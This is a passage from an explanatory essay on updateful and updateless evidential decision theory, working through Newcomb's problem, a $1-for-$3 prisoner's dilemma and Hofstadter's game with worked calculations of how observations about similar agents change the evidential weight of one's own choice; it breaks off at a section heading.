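# Updateful and Updateless Evidential Decision Theory: How Learning About Others Changes the Evidence in One's Own Action

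## What is an updateless evidential agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual answer is that it should choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (how much it wants that outcome) by the outcome's probability, then adds up the results. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that these probabilities should be conditional on the choice itself. For each option, the agent supposes that it has chosen that option and works out how likely each outcome is on that supposition.

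An updateless evidential agent evaluates a whole plan of behaviour this way, instead of a single act, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. This makes no difference for most everyday choices, but it can make a large difference when the agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose, because that evidence may shrink or vanish once the agent learns more about them.

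### Choosing by evidence

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, gave EDT its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision*, which reached its second edition in 1983. The expected utility of an act a is

E[U | a] = Σₓ P(x | a) · U(x)

where x runs over the possible outcomes, U(x) is the utility of x, and P(x | a) is the probability of x given that the agent does a.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 5 for passing with fun, 1 for passing without it, −2 for failing with fun, and −8 for failing without it. Whether she passes or fails, she prefers to have had the fun, which she gets by not studying. But she gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. The formula therefore gives studying a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying a value of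 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Nobody disputes that verdict, because studying also causes passing. In Newcomb's problem, however, an act is evidence for an outcome it doesn't cause. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that taking one box is strong evidence of getting a million and taking both is strong evidence of getting only a thousand, so an evidential agent takes one. With 95% confidence in the predictor, Schwarz calculates an expected value of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. Under the rival view, causal decision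 theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act only by what it causes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal formula as Σ P(K) · u(A, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The probability of K is the same whichever act A the agent is considering. In Newcomb's problem, the million is either already in the opaque box or not, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way, so a causal agent takes both.

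Defenders of CDT object that the one-boxer is only "managing the news", in David Lewis's phrase, meaning that they arrange to receive a good sign instead of producing a good result. Defenders of EDT point out that one-boxers end up rich. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor gave those people better boxes to begin with. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without settling it. Even someone who sides with EDT still has to choose between updateful and updateless reasoning.

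### The $1-for-$3 dilemma

Newcomb's predictor is a strange creature. A plainer case needs only two agents who think alike. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, has Alice and Bob each decide whether to pay $1 in order to send the other $3. Suppose that each cares only about their own money and that neither sees the other's choice before making their own. Paying is cooperating, and keeping the dollar is defecting. Alice's gains are:

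| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | $2 | −$1 |
| Alice defects | $3 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice is a dollar better off if she defects, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. Yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal agent in Alice's place defects, because her choice has no effect on Bob's.

An evidential agent has to ask what her choice indicates about Bob, who is her counterpart (another agent whose choice may be correlated with hers). Write p for the probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice cooperates, and q for the probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice defects. Then

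E[U | Alice cooperates] = 3p − 1

E[U | Alice defects] = 3q

and the first exceeds the second exactly when 3(p − q) > 1. The quantity p − q is what Finnveden labels d, for "difference". It measures Alice's evidential influence on Bob, and the rule for an evidential agent is short: cooperate when 3d > 1, that is, when d is above one third. (If d is exactly one third, she is indifferent.)

Suppose Alice is 80% confident that Bob will make the same choice as she does, whether she cooperates or defects. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and d is 0.6. Her expected payoff is $1.40 if she cooperates and $0.60 if she defects, so she pays.

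The rule depends on how much Alice's own choice changes the probability that Bob cooperates, not on how high that probability is. Suppose she thinks Bob is generous and will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.7 if she doesn't. She now expects more kindness from him than before, but d has dropped to 0.2. Cooperating is worth $1.70 and defecting is worth $2.10, so she keeps her dollar.

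The threshold of one third depends on the stakes. If each dollar paid sent the other agent $10, as in another of Finnveden's examples, the threshold would be one tenth. In general, the agent cooperates when d exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit of being helped.

Nothing passes between Alice and Bob, but d can still be above zero because Finnveden assumes that they may be running similar algorithms. A line of thought that leads one of them to cooperate then probably leads the other to cooperate too. He sets aside a different route to cooperation, in which Bob predicts Alice's choice and responds to the prediction. If Bob is an exact deterministic copy of Alice and receives the same inputs, d is 1. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to this kind of cooperation, uses the term "acausal influence" for whatever makes a near-copy more likely to cooperate when its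 original does, and notes that the influence presumably weakens as the two agents come to differ in more important ways. It also treats the influence as a property of particular decisions, not of agents, so Alice and Bob could be tightly correlated in the dollar dilemma and hardly correlated at all in what they order for lunch.

Alice's "influence" on Bob, d, is a fact about her probabilities rather than a physical effect on him, so it can change when she learns something. Finnveden also allows d to be conditional on a piece of evidence e, which can make its value higher or lower. So an evidential Alice who has just learned something about Bob has two candidate values of d, one with e and one without, and they may fall on opposite sides of one third.

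### Two ways to treat an observation

An updateful evidential agent uses the new value. It conditions on everything it has observed, then compares acts. If o is the observation, it takes the act a that maximises

E[U | a, o].

This is EDT as most philosophers understand it. According to *Egan and Agents*, a paper defending a revised version of the theory, EDT's core intuition is that an agent should take its total evidence into account, including any evidence its own act provides. Total evidence includes whatever the agent has already seen.

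An updateless evidential agent compares policies instead. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking the observation into account. Under the prior, the agent finds the policy that maximises

E[U | π]

and then, when it observes o, does whatever that policy assigns to o. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, marks the contrast with two terms from economics: an updateful agent maximises *ex interim* expected utility, reckoned from what it knows at the moment of acting, and an updateless agent maximises *ex ante* expected utility, reckoned from a prior.

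The updateless half of the idea comes from Wei Dai, who posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong in 2009. The post appeared on 13 August, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai imagined a decision algorithm that receives a string of memories and sensory data and returns an output. The algorithm works out what would follow from each possible output to that input, across all the possible worlds it cares about, and picks the best. It never sets the probability of some worlds to zero and rescales the rest, as Bayesian updating would. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formally states a later version, which ranks whole policies, whereas Dai's first version ranked responses to the one input received. Before receiving any input, the later algorithm computes an expected utility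 for every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. When an input arrives, it returns the output that the best mapping assigns to it.

### "Updateless" does not mean blind

The name invites a misunderstanding, namely that an updateless agent ignores what it sees. It does not, and a trivial case is enough to show it. A light comes on, red or blue with equal probability. The agent then presses a red or a blue button and wins $1 if the colours match. There are four policies:

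| Policy | Expected winnings under the prior |
|---|---|
| Always press red | $0.50 |
| Always press blue | $0.50 |
| Press the colour of the light | $1.00 |
| Press the other colour | $0.00 |

The updateless agent adopts the third policy, so it presses the red button when the light is red. An updateful agent also presses the red button, because seeing the red light makes it certain that red wins. The updateless agent doesn't change its probabilities when it sees the light, and uses the observation only to look up which action its policy prescribes.

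Dai's post contains a less trivial example called "Return of Bayes". An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule rewards accurate forecasts. Dai's algorithm searches for the mapping from past draws to forecasts that has the best average score. The best mapping states the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule after each draw makes the same forecasts. The updateless agent arrives at them because a policy of learning from the draws scores well under its prior.

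When do the two kinds of agent agree in general? Suppose that adopting a policy is no evidence about which observation will turn up, and that how things go after each observation depends only on what the agent does in response to that one. Then the value of a policy splits into separate pieces:

E[U | π] = Σₒ P(o) · E[U | π(o), o]

where π(o) is the act that the policy assigns to o. The way to make such a sum as large as possible is to make each piece as large as possible, and each piece, apart from the fixed weight P(o), is just what an updateful agent maximises after seeing o. The light and the urn both meet these conditions.

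The conditions can easily fail when Alice has a counterpart, Bob. How Alice would respond to one observation may be evidence about how Bob responds to a different one, in which case her response affects more than one term of the sum. An updateful agent that has seen o considers only the term for o, while an updateless agent considers the whole sum.

### Two separate questions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks these theories should be sorted by two separate questions, rather than ranked with CDT at the bottom, EDT above it and updateless decision theory at the top, as they often are. The first question is whether an agent should weigh the effects of its choice or the evidence the choice provides. The second is whether the agent should update on its observations before choosing. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, so there are four possible positions, and people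 do hold the mixed ones. Christiano describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, as holding a causal but updateless view.

The dollar dilemma and Newcomb's problem show why the axes need separating. An updateless *causal* agent asks which policy would have had the best effects if it had adopted it at the outset. In Newcomb's problem, it can take one box, as EDT recommends, provided its policy was in place early enough to affect the prediction. In the dollar dilemma, it keeps its dollar if Bob came to resemble it by coincidence and cannot see its policy, because no policy it adopts at any time has any effect on Bob. Cooperation there has to come from counting d, which an agent does because it is evidential. Updatelessness affects only which d it counts. If neither Alice nor Bob has observed anything before choosing, there is only one d to count, so the updateful and updateless evidential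 agents do the same thing.

Christiano also suspects that much of the disagreement along the updateless axis is about words. He says most causal decision theorists would agree that it is better to be the kind of agent that follows good policies. They would deny only that each act under such a policy is the "right" one at the moment the agent takes it.

Dai's 2009 proposal is not clearly evidential, because his algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition" module to estimate what follows from each possible output, and he left how that module works as an open problem. If the module estimates the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given that the agent has a particular policy, the result is updateless EDT.

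## How does learning about others weaken the evidence in one's own action?

Alice's choice can be evidence about Bob's only because both depend on a factor she doesn't fully know, which might be a way of reasoning they share or how readily people like them trust each other. Her choice gives her one piece of evidence about this factor, and so about Bob's choice. If she has already learned a lot about the factor from other sources, her own choice provides little further evidence about Bob's.

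Coins work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, although the first toss does nothing to the second. The bias links them. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time will expect heads with probability 0.7 on the second toss, whatever happened on the first. The bias then screens off one toss from the other. In general, a fact C screens off S from E when

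P(E | C, S) = P(E | C)

so that anyone who knows C learns nothing more about E from S. There are intermediate cases too. Someone who has watched a thousand tosses doesn't know the bias exactly, but one more toss will hardly change their estimate.

So the correlation between Alice and Bob depends partly on her ignorance. Oesterheld (2017) remarks in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that correlation between similar agents' decisions makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. Someone who sees one such agent cooperate should become more confident that the other will. But someone who watched the pair face the same decision repeatedly would find no correlation between their choices, just as they would find none between paired tosses of one biased coin over a long record.

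### A model with one unknown

Suppose that Alice, Bob and other agents like them all cooperate with the same probability t, and that their choices are independent given t. Alice doesn't know t. She thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and she regards her own choice as one more sample from the same distribution.

Let m be the mean of t, which is also the probability that any one agent cooperates. Alice and Bob both cooperate with probability E[t²], and this equals m² + Var(t), where the variance Var(t) measures how widely the possible values of t are spread. Dividing by the probability that Alice cooperates gives p, the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does:

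p = (m² + Var(t)) / m = m + Var(t)/m

The probability that Alice defects while Bob cooperates is E[t(1 − t)], which equals m(1 − m) − Var(t). Dividing by the probability that she defects, 1 − m, gives

q = m − Var(t)/(1 − m)

Subtracting q from p leaves her evidential influence:

d = Var(t)/m + Var(t)/(1 − m) = Var(t) / (m(1 − m))

The denominator is the variance of a single agent's choice, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from not knowing t. So d is the share of Alice's uncertainty about Bob's choice that comes from uncertainty about what they have in common. If she knows t, and t is neither 0 nor 1, then d is 0. If t can only be 0 or 1, all her uncertainty is about what they have in common, and d is 1, as it is for exact copies.

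A variance is never negative, so d is never negative here. Oesterheld considers whether real agents could be negatively correlated, so that Alice's cooperation would make Bob's less likely, and finds this implausible in general. Someone who thinks 0.1% of agents cooperate, and then learns that one chosen at random did, would normally raise the estimate, but negative correlation would require lowering it.

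With Alice's prior, m is 0.5 and Var(t) is 0.16, so d is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Now suppose she learns that Carol, another agent of the same kind, cooperated in a dilemma like hers. Carol's choice was nine times as likely if t is 0.9 as if it is 0.1, so Alice now gives t = 0.9 a probability of 0.9. The mean rises to 0.82, the variance falls to 0.0576, and d is 0.0576/0.1476, or about 0.39. A second cooperator lowers it to 0.08. In the $1-for-$3 dilemma, paying is worth 3p − 1 and keeping the dollar is worth 3q:

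| Cooperators seen | P(t = 0.9) | p | q | d | Paying | Keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | $1.46 | $0.54 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.39 | $1.67 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | $1.70 | $2.46 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | $1.70 | $2.67 |

An updateful Alice pays if she has seen nobody, and narrowly still pays if she has seen one cooperator. When she has seen two, d is far below one third and she keeps her dollar. Because she is already so confident that Bob will cooperate, her own choice barely changes her estimate of what he will do.

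The steep drop between one observation and two is easier to understand if we count Alice's own act as an observation. Cooperating is like seeing one more cooperator, and defecting cancels one she has already seen. If she has seen one cooperator, defecting would return her to her prior, where Bob is as likely to defect as to cooperate, and avoiding that is worth a dollar. If she has seen two, defecting would return her only to where she was after one, with Bob still 82% likely to cooperate.

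Bad news about others weakens her evidence as much as good news does. Had Carol defected, Alice would have put probability 0.9 on t = 0.1, and d would again have been 0.39. What lowers d is her growing certainty about t, in either direction. (Some observations don't have this effect. One cooperator and one defector, for example, leave her where she started.)

The exact numbers depend on the prior. If Alice had initially considered every value of t between 0 and 1 equally likely, d would have started at one third, then fallen to one quarter after one observation and one fifth after two. This decline is much slower, but she would have been indifferent at the start, so a single observation would be enough to make her defect.

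The model also assumes that Alice's choice remains a fair sample of t no matter how much she has seen. This is debatable, because Alice may have seen two cooperators when Bob has seen none. If she defects because of what she saw, her defection may not be evidence about what Bob will do.

### Seeing the counterpart's choice

So far Alice has learned only about agents who resemble Bob. If she sees what Bob himself did, she doesn't need to infer anything through t. If he cooperated, the probability that he cooperated is 1 whether or not she pays, so p − q is 0. If he defected, both probabilities are 0, so p − q is again 0. Finnveden derives the same result in his notation, showing that conditioning on the choice an agent hoped to influence reduces that influence to zero. Since d is 0, Alice should keep her dollar whatever Bob did, however alike they are.

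An agent who has lost her influence over one agent may still have reason to pay if someone else can reward her. Finnveden has Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, each able to pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on the right. Before choosing, each learns whether that neighbour paid. (To start the process, one of them at random receives a made-up report, so nobody can be quite sure that theirs is real.) Alice therefore has good evidence of what Carol, on her right, did, and has little influence left over Carol's choice. But any money Alice receives would come from Bob, on her left, whose choice she hasn't seen. She may well pay Carol because doing so is evidence that Bob will pay her. The relevant d is therefore the one for the agent who might help her.

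Reliable reports about others' choices can weaken the evidence in one's own action nearly as much as seeing those choices directly. Oesterheld shows this in the first part of an argument headed "Lack of knowledge is evidential power". He starts with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people, chosen because they think alike, each send in a C or a D without consulting the others. A C gives every other player $2, and a D gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everybody sends C and $5 if everybody sends D. A lone defector among cooperators gets the most, $43.

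A player who chooses C gives up $5, so an evidential player will choose it only if it is evidence of at least two and a half more cooperators among the other nineteen. If the player's influence on each of them is the same, d only has to be about 0.13. It could easily be higher among people picked for their similarity.

In Oesterheld's variation, "The Devious postal worker", a player writes a large C on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The worker there has spent years betting on how local people reply to Hofstadter, and now predicts their replies almost perfectly. He tells the player that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back the card with a pen so the player can change the answer.

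If his prediction is much better evidence than the player's own choice, the expected number of other cooperators is about the same whether the player now sends C or D:

E[other cooperators | I cooperate, report] ≈ E[other cooperators | I defect, report]

After hearing the worker's report, the player expects about one of the nineteen others to cooperate, whether the player sends C or D. Sending C is therefore worth about $2 and sending D about $7, so the player changes the C to a D. The player would also have switched if the worker had reported that all nineteen others were cooperating, because D would then be worth $43 and C $38.

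Every other player received a similar report at the post office, and nearly all of them defected after hearing it. So the forecast of mass defection came true partly because the worker shared it. Each player was right to use the information once they had it, but all of them would have done better if nobody had received any. Oesterheld's heading adds the word "evidential" to Paul Almond's phrase "lack of knowledge is power".

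He suspects that something like this explains why many people defect in such games even when no postal worker tells them about the others. They use a rough model of human psychology to quickly guess what the others will do. He thinks this is the usual situation on Earth, where people have so much other evidence about one another that their own choices add little. He doesn't regard defection after the report as the final answer, because a player who had committed to cooperating before entering the post office would have had reason to expect a better report.

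### Knowing one's own inclination

Alice can also get evidence about t from her own inclinations, without contact with anyone else. If t affects what she does, it presumably does so by affecting what she feels inclined to do, and she may be able to notice that inclination before she acts on it.

Philosophers came to this possibility through a standard objection to EDT, in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, smoking adds 1 to an agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that they don't. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining has −2, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Nearly everyone thinks this is bad advice, because the agent either has the gene or doesn't,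 and abstaining doesn't change that.

According to the "tickle defence", an evidential agent would not reason this way. The agent can feel whether they want to smoke. This desire (the "tickle") is already evidence of the gene, and acting on it provides no further evidence. Once the agent has taken the desire into account, the probability of cancer is the same, c, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is therefore worth 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so the agent should smoke, as a causal decision theorist would say.

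The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the defence its general form in the early 1980s. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act in some way only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore already has any evidence about the cause that the act could provide. Huttegger calls a proposition describing those beliefs and desires a "metatickle" and compares it to a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the relevant information in the data. Eells made the defence conditional on self-awareness, writing in 1985 of a decision maker who "monitors" the relevant aspects of deliberation (quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, 1986).

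If the defence works for smokers, it also threatens cooperation between Alice and Bob. Richard Jeffrey himself applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. He thought that once a prisoner has finished deliberating and knows which option they prefer, they know nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as they will after acting. On this view, an evidential Alice who examines herself carefully enough will find that d is close to 0, even though she has seen nobody else choose, so she'll keep her dollar.

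The model with t shows how much self-knowledge this takes. Suppose each agent is inclined to pay with probability t and otherwise inclined to keep the dollar. Suppose also that Alice knows her inclination exactly, but might still act against it for some reason unconnected with t. If she finds herself inclined to pay, that is as informative as seeing one cooperator, so Bob's probability of cooperating becomes 0.82 and stays there whether or not she then pays. So d is 0, paying is worth $1.46, and keeping the dollar is worth $2.46.

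Now suppose that she always acts on her inclination but has only a vague sense of what it is. The vague sense might raise her probability of paying from 0.5 to 0.8. It doesn't change p or q, because it is evidence about t only because it is evidence about which act she will perform, and p and q are already conditional on the act. They are still 0.82 and 0.18, so d is still 0.64. In this version, feeling fairly sure of what she will do doesn't weaken the evidence in her action.

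### Whether the inclination is known in time

David Lewis, who defended CDT, accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he denied that decision theory should be only for such agents. In a 1981 passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis says that a partly rational agent may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. The act therefore still gives that agent evidence about their own beliefs and desires.

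Ahmed devotes a section of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) to the tickle defence. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed endorses the defence and suggests that an agent without full information about their own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz thinks this is confused, because EDT requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires they actually have. An agent could always do that without knowing what they believe and desire, much as people can follow their language's grammar without being able to state it.

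Ahmed also suggests that an agent who doesn't know about a desire will discover it by deliberating. Schwarz replies that this information comes too late. While the agent is only somewhat confident that they will smoke, supposing that they will is still bad news. Once they are certain, smoking is no longer news, but by then they have made up their mind. The expected utility of not smoking is then undefined, because it is conditional on something with probability zero. Alice has the same problem in the version of the model where she always acts on her inclination.

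To show that ignorance of one's desires can matter, Schwarz describes a gene that causes cancer and separately causes a desire to smoke so overwhelming that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. The agent isn't a carrier but doesn't know it, slightly prefers to smoke, and badly wants to avoid cancer. Because all carriers smoke, abstaining would show that the agent isn't a carrier. That would be excellent news, so under EDT the agent should abstain. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, but if it is, the tickle defence fails there.

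This objection has a welcome consequence for Alice. If she can't tell what she is inclined to do until she does it, her choice keeps its evidential weight, so she still has a reason to cooperate. The same ignorance that causes problems for EDT with smokers also makes cooperation between similar strangers possible.

Even agents with excellent introspection may not reach d = 0. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which an agent moves towards whichever option currently looks better, while the correlation between act and world weakens as the agent becomes surer of what they will do. Suppose Alice deliberates like this and begins undecided, with d above one third. Paying looks better, so she leans towards it, and d shrinks until it reaches one third. The two options are then worth the same, and she has no reason to lean further either way. She stays there,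 nearly decided on paying. Skyrms described the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger argues that a rational agent wouldn't stop at that point. As long as her act is still correlated with Bob's, she may have more to discover about her own attitudes, and a temporary tie between two options is no reason to stop looking. In his model, the correlation keeps shrinking even when the options are tied, and an evidential agent ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An Alice who deliberated this way would end up defecting. He admits that this needn't happen if the agent believes that something hidden from introspection influences her choices. He says that such an agent doesn't act with "integrity", meaning that her choice doesn't come purely from her beliefs, desires and decision rule. He answers Lewis that if we want to compare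 EDT and CDT as guides, we should compare them at their best, and that every decision theory has requirements that imperfect agents can't meet.

That reply is a fair defence of EDT, but it doesn't settle what Alice should expect of Bob, because it leaves open what they share. There is a better reason to separate her case from the smoker's. When a gene makes people smoke, an agent who abstains after reading a study about the gene and applying EDT has acted for a reason the gene didn't cause. Oesterheld compares this to finding a wet lawn when you know the sprinkler has been on. The sprinkler already explains the wet lawn, so the lawn is no evidence of rain. Likewise, the study and the reasoning already explain the abstaining, so it is no evidence about the gene.

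In the dollar dilemma, the factor that Alice and Bob share may be the reasoning itself. If Alice pays because she has worked out that similar agents do better by paying, Bob may have the same reason, and her discovery that she acted on it is evidence that he will too. It is not evidence about people who reject that kind of argument. Oesterheld gives the example of a game against nineteen players who make fun of such arguments at every opportunity, where cooperating on these grounds would be fairly hopeless.

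Knowing where the reasoning starts also doesn't always reveal where it ends. Hofstadter compared his players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who figure out the answer rather than choose it. A child who knows that the whole class has the same problem still doesn't know what the others will write until she has done the division. Likewise, Alice might know her own beliefs and desires perfectly, and know that Bob's are just like hers, but still have to reach her own conclusion before she can predict his. While she is working it out, d can be high. Once she has reached her conclusion but not yet handed over the dollar, she is in the position Jeffrey described, where she already knows almost everything about Bob that she could learn from paying.

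## Does every observation weaken that evidence?

Learning Carol's choice weakened the evidence in Alice's own choice, but not every observation has this effect. Some leave the evidence in her choice as strong as before, on average, and some strengthen it. An observation can even make an act evidence for something it had no bearing on before.

A standard result in probability, the law of total covariance, helps to sort these cases. Let A be 1 if Alice cooperates and 0 if she defects, and let B be the same for Bob. Their covariance is

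Cov(A, B) = P(both cooperate) − P(Alice cooperates) · P(Bob cooperates)

which is positive when the two choices tend to go together and zero when they are independent. Dividing it by the variance of Alice's own choice gives her evidential influence:

d = Cov(A, B) / Var(A)

Now suppose Alice is about to make an observation O. She doesn't know what she will see, but she can work out what the covariance would be after each possible result, and take the average. The law gives this average:

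E[Cov(A, B | O)] = Cov(A, B) − Cov(E[A | O], E[B | O])

Here E[A | O] is her updated probability that she will cooperate, and E[B | O] is her updated probability that Bob will. She should therefore expect the remaining covariance to equal the current covariance minus a term that measures how much the observation will move her two forecasts in the same direction. If an observation makes her more confident that each of them will cooperate, she has already learned part of what she would have learned from her own cooperation.

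In the model with the unknown t, the covariance starts at 0.16. Carol's choice moves Alice's two forecasts together, from 0.5 to either 0.82 or 0.18. Each moves by 0.32, so the term to subtract is 0.32², or 0.1024. That leaves a covariance of 0.0576, the same as the variance of t after one observation.

### When the two forecasts move apart

The law does not require the two forecasts to move together. If one tends to rise when the other falls, the last term is negative, and subtracting it raises the expected covariance.

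Suppose people are a little more generous after lunch, and a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob chooses after lunch, with the other choosing before. They share an unknown t, equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Whoever chooses after lunch pays with probability t + 0.1, and the other pays with probability t − 0.1. Before Alice learns the result of the toss, the shared t makes their choices more alike, while the difference in timing makes them less alike. Her d is 0.32, just under the threshold of one third for the $1-for-$3 dilemma, so she keeps her dollar.

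Then she learns who chooses when. The lunch no longer adds to her uncertainty, but t still does, and d rises to 0.375. If she chooses after lunch, paying is worth $0.65 and keeping the dollar is worth $0.53. If she chooses before lunch, the figures are $1.48 and $1.35. So an updateful Alice pays whichever way the coin landed, although she would have kept her dollar if nobody had told her who chooses when.

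### Facts about how Bob thinks

Finnveden identifies a class of observations that neither raise nor lower influence on average. One of his examples is whether Wikipedia lists Bob as a former lumberjack. Such a fact might make Alice think Bob more like her or less like her, but her paying a dollar is no evidence about his old job. Call the fact e, with possible values T (true) and F (false). The condition is

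P(e = T | Alice cooperates) = P(e = T | Alice defects)

Finnveden calls his general version of this the "no prediction" assumption. Under this assumption, no agent's actions are evidence about anything another agent observes, except the single choice that the first agent hopes to influence and its causal effects. He concedes that the name is slightly misleading, because the assumption also rules out observing an agent's action or anything else that correlates with it.

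The proof takes three lines. Take p and q as before, and add a subscript for the value of e, so that p_T is the value of p once Alice also knows that e is true. Each overall probability is an average over the two values of e:

p = P(T) · p_T + P(F) · p_F

q = P(T) · q_T + P(F) · q_F

In general, the weights in the first line would be P(T | Alice cooperates) and P(F | Alice cooperates), and those in the second would be conditional on her defecting. The assumption makes them equal, so the second line can be subtracted from the first term by term:

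d = P(T) · d_T + P(F) · d_F

The right-hand side is the influence Alice should expect to have after learning e. It equals the influence she has now.

The law of total covariance gives the same result. If Alice's choice is no evidence about e, then e is no evidence about her choice, so her forecast of her own choice doesn't change when she learns e. A constant forecast has zero covariance with anything else, so the term to be subtracted is zero.

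Finnveden's main illustration is a button that reveals a fact which Alice considers equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, her influence over Bob is total and d is 1. If it is false, she has none and d is 0. Her d before pressing the button is the mean, 0.5. To put this into the dollar dilemma, suppose that when the fact is false Bob pays with probability 0.5 whatever Alice does:

| What Alice knows | p | q | d | Paying | Keeping |
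|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $1.25 | $0.75 |
| The fact is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| The fact is false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

Alice would have paid without the button. After pressing it, she pays only if the fact is true. Her average influence is still 0.5, but it now comes entirely from the cases where Bob resembles her.

Evidence can also make cooperation more likely, even though the average of d stays the same. In another of Finnveden's examples, d is 0.5 if a piece of evidence comes out one way and 0.1 if it comes out the other. If the two results are equally likely, d starts at 0.3 and Alice keeps her dollar. After seeing the evidence, she pays if d is 0.5, which happens half the time.

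Finnveden describes two kinds of information such a button could provide. In the ordinary case, Alice knows which algorithms her decision correlates with but not which algorithm Bob runs, and the button gives her information about Bob's algorithm. In the stranger case, she already has all the facts she will ever get about both algorithms but is confused about what correlation amounts to, and the button reports what she would conclude after enough reflection. He warns that the second case involves uncertainty about logic or philosophy, which ordinary probability theory handles badly, so the proof may not carry over to it.

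### Where the proof stops

The condition fails when Alice observes somebody's choice. The extreme case is observing Bob's own act, because any influence she has over Bob makes her choice evidence about what she would see him do. The weights in the two lines of the proof then differ, and much of the gap between p and q can come from this difference. Once she has seen his act, d is 0 whichever act it was, so its average is also 0.

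Carol's act is a milder case. In the model with t, Alice assigns a probability of 0.82 to Carol cooperating if Alice herself cooperates, and 0.18 if Alice defects. So the condition fails here too, and d falls.

This limits a rule of thumb that Finnveden suggests. He thinks that, given the "no prediction" assumption, someone estimating how much influence Alice had over Bob can safely take account of anything that isn't a causal result of Bob's action. But Carol's choice isn't a causal result of Bob's action or Alice's, and learning it still weakens the evidence. The rule works only because the assumption excludes observations like Carol's choice. Finnveden says it seems tricky, in general, to determine which evidence is good to update on. When the assumption is in doubt, it is safer to use the proof's test, which is whether Alice's act would have been evidence about the observation.

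Bob's old job passes the test, but a survey of how generous former lumberjacks are would probably fail it if Alice had once been a lumberjack herself, since her own generosity would then be slight evidence about the survey's result.

### Getting lost influence back

An agent can also regain influence it lost through an earlier observation. Alice sees Carol cooperate, which lowers her d from 0.64 to 0.39. Then she sees Dave, another agent of the same kind, defect. The evidence from Dave's choice cancels the evidence from Carol's, so Alice is back at even odds about t and her d returns to 0.64.

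Dave's defection restored her influence because it surprised her. After seeing Carol, she gave Dave a 0.82 probability of cooperating, which would lower d to 0.08, and a 0.18 probability of defecting, which would raise it to 0.64. She therefore expected d to fall, on average, from 0.39 to 0.82 × 0.08 + 0.18 × 0.64, or about 0.18.

The recovery also depends on her prior. With only two possible values of t, the two observations cancel exactly and leave her as uncertain about t as she was at the start. If she had instead begun by treating every value of t between 0 and 1 as equally likely, one cooperator and one defector would have suggested a t near the middle. That information would have left her d lower than it was at the start.

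Discrediting a source has a similar effect and doesn't require balance. If a player in Hofstadter's game learns that the postal worker invented his forecast, the forecast no longer gives the player any information about the other nineteen, and the player's own choice is again as strong evidence about their choices as it was before the trip to the post office.

### A letter about termites

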